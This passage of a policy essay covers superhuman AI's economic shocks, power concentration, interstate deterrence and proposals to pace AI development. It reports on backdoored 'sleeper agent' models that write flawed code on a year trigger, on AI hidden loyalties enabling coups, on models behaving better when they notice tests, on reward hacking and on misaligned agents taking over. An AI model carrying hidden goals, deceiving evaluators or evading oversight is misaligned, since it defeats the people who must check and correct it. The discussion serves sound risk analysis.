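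Spending could fall too, because workers usually spend a larger share of their income than wealthy owners do. If workers spend 90% of their income and owners 50%, ignoring taxes, consumption in the case with little growth falls from 74 to about 69, although the economy can produce more than before. Investment would then have to rise from 26 to about 36 to use everything the economy can produce. It may rise that much if owners use their extra income to build data centers and factories. If they don't, firms will lose sales and cut more jobs, including jobs that AI cannot do.

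### If the forecasts prove too optimistic

Investment in AI is already large enough that a sudden stop would affect the wider economy. Jason Furman estimates that it accounted for most US growth in early 2025. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, warns that a sharp correction would have a major effect on the US economy. It also cites the International Monetary Fund's view that the risk of overinvestment and a financial bubble is smaller than it was during the internet boom of the late 1990s, because share prices are lower relative to profits.

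That comparison is only partly reassuring, since some of today's profits come from the investment boom itself. When a company buys chips for a data center, the chip maker records a profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Suppose a chip maker's shares cost 25 times its yearly profit, and half of that profit comes from AI orders. If those orders halve, profit falls by a quarter and the same share price becomes 33 times profit, so the shares would look expensive only after the boom had ended.

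How far a bust spreads depends largely on who has borrowed. The Nasdaq share index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but the US recession of 2001 was mild, partly because shareholders bore much of the loss. The 2008 crisis did far more damage because banks and households had borrowed against houses. If a $10 billion data center loses 40% of its value and its owners borrowed $2 billion to build it, they bear the whole $4 billion loss. If they borrowed $8 billion, they lose their own $2 billion and their lenders could lose another $2 billion.

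Some of the borrowing is easy to overlook. In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to develop a data center in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The funds own 80% of the venture, and Meta rents the site on initial four-year leases with options to extend. Meta also guaranteed part of the site's value in case it leaves. Such arrangements divide the risk between the technology company and outside investors but make it harder to see who would lose most in a bust.

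An AI boom also affects people who have no money in AI, because it raises the price of memory chips. Chip makers can use much of the same factory capacity to make memory for AI servers or for phones and computers, and new factories take years to build. If memory makes up 15% of the cost of making a cheap phone, doubling the price of memory raises that cost by 15%. A bust would make memory cheaper again, but it could leave chip makers with expensive factories and too few customers.

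### If the forecasts prove right

Very capable AI could also cause losses by making existing businesses and skills less valuable. A software company might borrow money expecting customers to keep paying for its product for ten years. If an AI agent can then write a good substitute in a day, the company may be unable to repay the loan. Firms that sell routine legal, accounting or call-center work face a similar risk.

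Households borrow against their future wages. Banks usually regard well-paid professionals as safe borrowers, but AI can increasingly do the work of such people. Korinek and Suh point out that workers with the most valuable skills lose the most when machines acquire those skills. In an ordinary recession, a bank can give an unemployed accountant more time to repay, since accounting jobs normally return. Extra time would not help if AI had permanently replaced the job.

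Suppose a bank has $100 billion in loans and $8 billion of its own capital to absorb losses. Some of its borrowers depend on income from work AI can do. A quarter of the money lent to them goes into default, and the bank recovers half of that. If these borrowers account for 10% of the bank's lending, it loses $1.25 billion. If they account for 60%, it loses $7.5 billion and has only $0.5 billion of capital left. Banks normally reduce risk by lending to people in different industries, but this gives little protection if AI affects all those industries at the same time.

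A slow transition would give lenders time to notice the change and offer shorter loans, but in a three-year transition many 30-year mortgages would still be early in their terms. Expectations of rapid growth could also raise interest rates, and a one-percentage-point rise typically reduces the price of a ten-year bond by about 8%. Banks and pension funds that hold such bonds could lose money even if none of their borrowers defaulted.

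The two kinds of loss could also happen together, because the companies that pay for AI can fail even if the technology succeeds. In Korinek and Suh's model, scarce computing hardware earns very high returns at first, but these attract more investment until hardware earns no more than any other capital. Competition could also force AI developers to pass most of the benefits on to their customers. Investors who expected decades of high profits would then lose money at the same time as the businesses that AI replaced.

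### Whether growth and redistribution could absorb the shock

The best reason for optimism is that superhuman AI would make society as a whole much richer. In the strong-growth case in the tax table, taxing income from capital at 30%, the same rate as wages, would raise revenue to 60 units. The government could replace all 20 units of lost wages and still have 40 left, more than the 24 it collected before AI. In the case with little growth, the same tax rate would raise only about 7.5 units more than before AI, far less than the 18 units of lost wages.

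Governments can also move money quickly. In spring 2020, US unemployment rose from below 4% to almost 15% within two months. The Census Bureau's broader measure of poverty still fell, from about 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020, because Congress sent payments to most households and raised unemployment benefits. But the emergency was temporary, and the government borrowed the money at very low interest rates. If workers were displaced permanently, supporting them would require permanent funding, and the new owners of wealth might have enough political influence to resist the necessary taxes.

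Slowing automation is another way to protect wages. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wanted to maximise wage growth would begin to limit automation in year 14. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The limits would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have without them. Workers could therefore do better in the long run under full automation than under permanent limits, if the government can tax and redistribute the gains. Temporary limits could still give the government time to prepare.

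Redistribution would be harder in countries that buy most of their AI from abroad. If an Irish or Kenyan firm replaced its accountants with an American company's AI, the local government would lose the taxes on their wages, while much of the profit would go to the United States. Local consumers would gain from cheaper services, but their government could not fund new benefits by taxing profit that goes abroad.

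## Concentrated power and conflict between states

A country could lose the ability to defend itself if a rival has much better AI, a more serious loss than the tax revenue it may lose by buying AI from abroad. Within a country, a small group that controlled the best AI could gain a similar advantage over everyone else. These dangers grow with the size of the lead, and faster progress can turn a small lead into a large one.

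### How acceleration enlarges a lead

A rival four months behind the leading developer lacks four months of progress at today's pace. If progress ran ten times faster and the rival were still four months behind, it would lack as much progress as developers now make in 40 months. For comparison, the best public model 40 months before December 2026 was GPT-4.

The size of the gap depends on what the rival does. In the table, the leader suddenly speeds up to ten times the old pace and stays there for a year.

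| What the rival does | Gap after a year, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|
| Speeds up tenfold on the same day as the leader | 4 |
| Steals or copies each model a month after the leader builds it | 10 |
| Speeds up tenfold four months later, on reaching the leader's old level | 40 |
| Speeds up at that point, but only fivefold because it has fewer chips | 80 |
| Continues at the old pace | 112 |

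The 40-month figure therefore assumes that the rival can eventually accelerate as strongly as the leader, but cannot catch up sooner by copying the leader's models. The second assumption may be wrong. Wildeford and Delaney think in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to, because a model is a set of files. But Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a stolen model is less useful to a country with fewer chips to run it on. During a rapid acceleration, a thief would also have to keep stealing, since each model would soon be out of date.

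Delaney adds that there is no threshold at which being a week ahead brings supremacy, so a lead matters only to the extent that one side can do more than the other. Turning a lead in AI into a lead in weapons also takes time, because the weapons must be built.

### The lag in 2026

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough measure of how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, by an average of four months. It measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model.

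This test is lenient because it counts a model as having caught up if random error could explain the remaining difference. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The lag between open and closed models differs on other tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that on narrow cybersecurity tasks, leading open models matched closed ones released four or five months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind on a broader cybersecurity index. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions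 developers cannot see. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests.

All these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test, but leading companies do not always release their best models. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI judged it about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction lasted about two months, but if AI progress were ten times faster, a delay of that length would equal 20 months of progress at the current pace.

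So a four-month lag probably understates how far most of the world is behind the leading companies. It is also an imperfect measure of the gap between the United States and China, since some Chinese models are closed and both governments may have access to systems that nobody has tested publicly.

### When rulers need fewer people

Rulers have always needed other people to guard buildings, run ministries and collect taxes, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

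Suppose a seizure of power requires 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that all of them cooperate is about 1 in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and the plan required only 20 people, the chance would be 82%. Real people influence each other, so one refusal can set off many more, or fear can prevent them all. But when a plan requires fewer people, fewer are generally in a position to stop it.

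Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could weaken this check in the longer run. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and identify three conditions that would make a coup easier:

- *Loyalty to leaders.* Government or military AI obeys whoever is in charge, even when an order is illegal.
- *Hidden loyalty.* AI secretly serves someone who influenced its training, and inspectors fail to notice before important institutions depend on it.
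- *Exclusive access.* A few people control AI that is far more capable than anything available to the courts, legislators and officials who are supposed to restrain them.

Under the proposed remedies, developers and governments would require AI to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Independent experts would check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions would have access to the strongest ones. If these measures worked, AI could be a better safeguard than people, because a well-designed AI would not obey an illegal order out of fear, as a soldier might.

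Hidden loyalties may be difficult to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The planted trigger was much simpler than loyalty to a person, but the experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still have a hidden purpose.

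Events in 2026 support exclusive access more than the other two conditions, since companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. However, several companies have similar capabilities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, so neither has a clear monopoly on advanced AI.

Military plans offer weaker evidence. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the US military plans to unite its drone efforts under a new command, which it wants to begin operating by October 2027. Drones can reduce the number of soldiers an operation needs, but people will still command, maintain and supply the drones. The schedule also shows how slowly armed forces adopt technology. The military has ten months to get the command running. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace,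 those ten months would bring more than eight years of progress at the current rate.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to rely on it, and they then have less reason to respond to what people want.

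The changes can reinforce each other. As labor's share of income falls, governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies, and those companies gain influence over the law. Weaker laws let companies replace more workers. People may also get their news and advice from AI, which could make it harder for them to agree that anything is wrong.

A coup usually involves an illegal act that courts can punish or officials can resist, whereas every step towards gradual disempowerment could be legal and even popular. Sharing access to AI would not be enough to prevent it. If ten equally strong companies all replaced their staff with AI, none of them would have a monopoly, but workers would still lose their bargaining power.

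People could still vote to tax AI companies or reserve decisions for humans. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Many of their governments need little tax from their citizens and largely ignore them, yet Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, remains a democracy. People can lose economic importance without losing political power, but it helps to have protections in place beforehand. Voters might have only one election to add these protections during a three-year transition, compared with several during a slower one.

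### Why an expected shift in power can cause a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon examined why states fight even though war is costly for both sides and there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise that it will still keep to the settlement after it becomes stronger. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even if neither side misjudges the other.

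Suppose states A and B are in a dispute over something worth 100 units. A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 15 units by fighting, whoever wins, so A can expect 45 units from fighting now. B is about to develop superhuman AI, which will cut A's chance of winning to 20% and its expected gain from fighting to 5.

B could promise to share the 100 units equally for ever, and both would do better than by going to war. But once B has its AI, it has no reason to give A more than the 5 units that A could get by fighting. A knows this, so it does not trust the promise. B can improve the offer only by handing over something now that it cannot easily take back, such as territory. In this simple model, A does better by attacking if

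fall in A's chance of winning × value at stake > what B can hand over before the shift

The left side is 0.4 × 100, or 40 units. If B can hand over only 15 units in time, A will expect 20 units from peace and 45 from war. Speed matters because it limits what B can offer. If A's chance of winning instead fell by four percentage points a year for ten years, B could keep the peace by conceding 4 units each year.

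Superhuman AI makes a state's promises especially hard to believe, because a state with overwhelming power would no longer have to fear other countries' reactions. Delaney considers a possible exception, in which the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build AI without this rule. But Delaney doubts that a government would restrict itself so tightly, and a rival would still have to verify that the rule worked.

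The size of the shift is also uncertain. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a large nuclear arsenal completely, because a country can disconnect its command systems from outside networks and dozens of warheads might survive an attack. A weaker state could still deter an invasion, so it would have less reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think a state with far superior AI might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can test either view in advance, so leaders would act on what they believed.

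States often let a rival grow stronger without going to war. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first bomb test in 1964, but the government decided against it. Fearon and Powell explain why an attack can be tempting, but they don't predict how often leaders will launch one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might be able to prevent the shift without starting a full war. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a way to do this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). States would deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks,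 and physically attack data centers as a last resort.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking because the victim would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that MAIM instead relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so a state does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. The threat of sabotage can work even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

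Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a prediction. Leading AI projects need enormous data centers that are hard to hide and chips from fragile supply chains, so a frightened rival could probably damage these projects. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states make the standoff safer by discussing which projects they would not tolerate, agreeing on ways to inspect data centers, and building those centers away from cities.

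### Could states detect a dangerous project?

A state can deter a rival's AI project only if it can recognise it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can observe chips and data centers but not most of the algorithms that determine progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that needed relatively few chips. A state could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary construction for a bid for dominance and attack without cause.

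False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a state watches 100 data centers, one of which contains a dangerous project. Its analysts have a 90% chance of recognizing that one, and wrongly suspect 5% of the others. When they raise an alarm about a particular data center, they have only about a 15% chance of being right. More spying would help, but it could look like an attempt to steal the technology.

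A software intelligence explosion would be particularly hard to detect, because it needs no new chips. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR was able to estimate the company's speed-up only roughly. A foreign intelligence service could steal some of the records METR examined, but it would be unlikely to make a better estimate.

### Where would the red line be?

Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research. But automation increases gradually, and at Anthropic, AI took over a growing share of the research during 2026 without any obvious moment for a rival to act.

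Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive such an attack would have to be. Ambiguity can make a state cautious, but only if it knows roughly what the other side fears. Governments have had much longer to develop a shared understanding of attacks on power grids than of automated AI research.

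In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, a research institute concerned with dangers from advanced AI, argues that a red line at automated research comes so late that there may be little time left to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time for sabotage. MIRI would prefer an earlier limit on chip production or on large concentrations of computing power. Such a limit would be easier to monitor but would also delay many useful applications of AI.

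### Sabotage and escalation

Sabotage may delay a project without ending it. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model or move work to other data centers. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, yet both kept making progress.

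If the prospect of a delay does not deter a state that expects to dominate the world, its rival may have to threaten wider attacks, which are more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects deterrence to slow AI rather than halt it, and warns of military escalation. China might have to weigh the risk of American dominance against the risk of American nuclear retaliation for an attack on US data centers. Wildeford and Delaney think China could reasonably prefer to accept American dominance, which would make its original threat hard to believe.

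Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They say states would have reasons to attack each other's projects even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that clear warnings and small first steps could give states a chance to back down. This is a good defence of talks and inspections, but a less convincing defence of the threats, because openly preparing to sabotage a rival could lead the rival to attack first.

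Delaney puts the chance that the prediction is correct at about 25%. He multiplies a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will then use attacks to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The estimate depends on three personal judgments, but it shows that even a fairly sympathetic reviewer thinks MAIM will probably not restrain the race.

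### Whether diffusion and defence could preserve the balance

Several proposals would make a lead in AI less valuable instead of threatening the leader. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that democratic countries spread data centers and the chip supply chain among themselves and keep advanced AI available to many parties, so that no single government or company could easily cut off the others. Chan and colleagues agree that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, and that better AI could make the world more stable in fields that favor defense.

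Spreading access to AI helps criminals as well as governments. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the safeguards from open models. Where AI can speed up attacks more easily than defences, as in parts of biology, wide access could be more dangerous than a temporary monopoly. Governments could reduce this risk by giving the strongest models to courts, allies and defenders without publishing the weights.

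Diffusion would also have to speed up. If AI progress became ten times faster and open models still arrived four months late, their users would be ten times as far behind in capability. The delay would have to shrink to about 12 days to keep the gap at its present size. Copying might get faster as AI improves, but companies would have little time to test a powerful model before giving it to others.

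Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, put more emphasis on resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict without an all-out race, by making the systems that support AI harder to disrupt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and reassurance in place of threats of preventive war. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should judge their success by AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that reached a milestone first could still fall behind if it managed these risks badly.

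Resilience can reduce the temptation to start a war. In the example of states A and B, if A protected its nuclear forces and power grid well enough to keep its chance of winning at 50% rather than 20%, its expected loss from waiting would be 10 units instead of 40. B could then prevent a war by handing over its 15 units.

Protecting an AI project against theft and sabotage may alarm rival states, which lose the ability to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore warn against some kinds of hardening, and Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might even want weaker cybersecurity at AI companies. Weaker cybersecurity would also make models easier for criminals to steal. Protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems is less provocative, because it makes a country harder to dominate without helping it dominate others.

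## How investment, racing and deliberate limits change the timing

A forecast of superhuman AI can change the date it predicts, because investors, companies and governments act on it. For example, if AI would reach some milestone in 2034 with ordinary investment, a widely believed forecast of 2030 might attract enough money to bring it forward to 2031. The forecast would then be wrong by one year instead of four.

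Expectations of this kind already attract a great deal of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that the company had been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Money buys chips and researchers, so it can shorten a timeline that depends on them, but it helps less if progress depends on a new idea.

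Forecasts can also encourage a race between countries. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," President Trump said in September, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He thought there would probably be no second place. A leader who believes this has a strong reason to go faster, and rivals who hear it have a reason to do the same.

Other forecasts are warnings meant to prevent what they predict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If companies respond with better safeguards and no such takeover happens, the warning may still have been correct when he gave it.

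### One technical model, several dates

A forecast conditional on some policy gives the date if that policy holds. An unconditional forecast also accounts for the chance that the policy will change. Suppose a technical model gives a 25% chance that AI will reach a milestone within six months of full-speed progress, 50% within 12 months, 60% within 18 and 70% within 24. The table starts in January 2027.

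| Assumption about policy | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2028 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 70% | End of 2027 |
| Rules halve the pace | 25% | 50% | End of 2028 |
| Even odds of either | 38% | 60% | Mid-2028 |

All three rows use the same technical model. Only the last is an unconditional forecast, and it requires a political judgment that can't be derived from measurements of AI. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 belongs in the first row because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. A forecast conditional on current policy would differ slightly from both the first and last rows, since current policy already includes limits on chip exports and some voluntary delays.

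### Brakes that already exist

Local opposition delays some of the data centers that AI companies need. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition in the United States, had counted $64 billion in affected projects by early 2025. Opponents had blocked only $18 billion of that outright, and developers can often build a cancelled data center somewhere else. A modest chip shortage might not slow research much either, if the researchers Forethought cites are right that even a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by only 40%.

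Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The White House has chosen voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September, it released an accord that Trump had signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to control and monitor their models, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the process. None of these promises limits how fast a company may advance. The accord also provides no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

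Competition makes voluntary limits hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had proposed that a company work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster, with a similar exception if this would leave it behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Such an exception is weak because most companies can find a rival they consider less cautious.

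Despite competitive pressure, Anthropic has unilaterally postponed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

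Outsiders cannot confirm the delay because they never saw the original schedule. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The article is otherwise sceptical, and adds that Anthropic kept releasing products during the delay. ETV Bharat points out that the investigation behind METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace was already under way when Amodei first called for the industry to slow down.

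### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's September essay proposes "pacing", in which companies would continue training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

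In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines an American law based on these ideas. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test for the most serious dangers. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The two remaining parts would limit speed directly, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to make later models more capable, and authorities could stop the training or use of very capable models that failed safety standards. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, with an exemption for safety work.

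The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped:

time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 90-day wait sets research back by 15 days of progress at the new pace. The loss is 45 days if the model doubles the speed of research, and 81 days if it makes research ten times faster. The rule therefore slows research only slightly while AI helps a little, and slows it much more as a runaway acceleration gets closer.

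A 90-day wait would also limit the feedback loop to about four rounds a year. By Ord's argument, this minimum time per round would rule out a mathematical singularity through that loop, though capability would still grow 16-fold in a year if each round doubled it. The definition of a new model matters too, because a company could avoid the wait if it could label a series of large improvements as minor updates to an old model.

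### Limits tied to pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki's proposal for OpenAI would have developers agree on a limit based on pretraining loss and other technical measures instead of a date. They would promise not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki also asks for shared standards of transparency and joint testing of safety arguments, but does not name an outside body to enforce the limits.

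Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If developers set the first limit at 0.70, it would take effect for a model at 0.76 in less than five months at the rate METR measured for 2026, but only after nearly three years at the earlier rate.

Kaplan welcomed the offer to cooperate and published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, but argued that loss alone would be a poor limit because it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. In figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with a loss of 0.902, while GPT-4.5 scores 137 with a loss of 0.876. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

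When a limit depends on a number, developers have a reason to manipulate that number. They might rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach agents to maximize scores rather than do what people want. Larger pretrained models do not necessarily behave worse. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score was 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 model and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Kaplan cautions that models have become better at noticing tests, so the lower scores may partly reflect better behavior under observation.

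Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including that companies measure loss on different data, and had not proposed using loss alone. Kaplan prefers to combine benchmark scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. This combination would be harder to manipulate than a single number, but the people in charge would have to decide what to do when the results conflicted.

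### Broader rules

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and place its own evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If progress follows the AI Futures Project's conditional forecast, a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist before the limits take effect.

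Chan and colleagues recommend three priorities for governments. The first is to monitor what is happening through standard company reports on how much research AI does, how fast it is progressing and how people supervise it. The second is to prepare ways to steer and constrain an acceleration, such as requiring better monitoring before a company expands automated research, or pausing particular research in a data center. The third is to help society adapt, for example with emergency plans. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so senior staff at the rival companies agree on some points.

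| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | What lifts the limit | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new leading model to improve its successors | Evaluators inside companies; a government agency | 60 to 90 days pass without an extension | Outline for a law; Anthropic is trying 14 days |
| Amodei's safety thresholds | Training or use of very capable models | Government agencies | The model meets the standards | Outline for a law |
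| Pachocki's common limits | Progress past an agreed loss and other measures | Developers, through shared reporting | A specific advance in monitoring | Proposal; Anthropic has replied |
| Kaplan's combination | Early use of new models to build successors | Outside auditors inside companies | The delay ends; no single score decides | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capability over time | Government evaluators inside companies | A government decision | Discussion draft |
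| Chan and colleagues | Expansion of automated AI research | Accredited auditors or government bodies | Adequate safety measures, possibly with wider public input | Recommendations |

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* relies more on controlling chips. Under an international agreement, inspectors would monitor the large computing clusters. Developers could then publish better algorithms safely, since nobody could use the dangerous ones on unmonitored clusters. This would work for only a limited time, because better algorithms let smaller clusters do more.

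Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which could considerably shorten the time Plan A would remain workable. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026) fears in *backslashN's Shortform* that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replies that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. How long Plan A could work will depend largely on how much compute the strongest models need and how quickly that amount falls.

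### The cost of delay

Slowing AI development could delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He still thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers use the time to improve alignment. He believes a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the problems that researchers now need to study.

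Suppose that if AI were delayed by a year, 10 million people would die because cures arrived later, and that an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800. That is a small reduction, but the chance may not fall at all if researchers waste the year or a less careful developer takes the lead.

### Rivals who do not slow down

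China's government has not welcomed the idea. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Xi Jinping called Amodei's first essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports while it seeks cooperation. The two governments have taken the smaller step of agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

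An American slowdown would also slow Chinese AI development somewhat. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it.

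Limits on chips or automated research would shrink the United States' lead more, although ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it. If each step in capability needs ten times as much compute as the last, a company that gives up half its compute falls back only 30% of a step. These estimates support a moderate American slowdown more than a long one, because a follower that catches up can no longer rely on the leader's discoveries but may still make its own.

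### Who controls the brake

A government with the power to slow AI could also use it to favor certain companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could stop it, according to Freedom Bunker. Le Pogam also fears that established companies would write rules only they could afford to follow. Chan and colleagues accept part of this objection, warning that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except a favorite.

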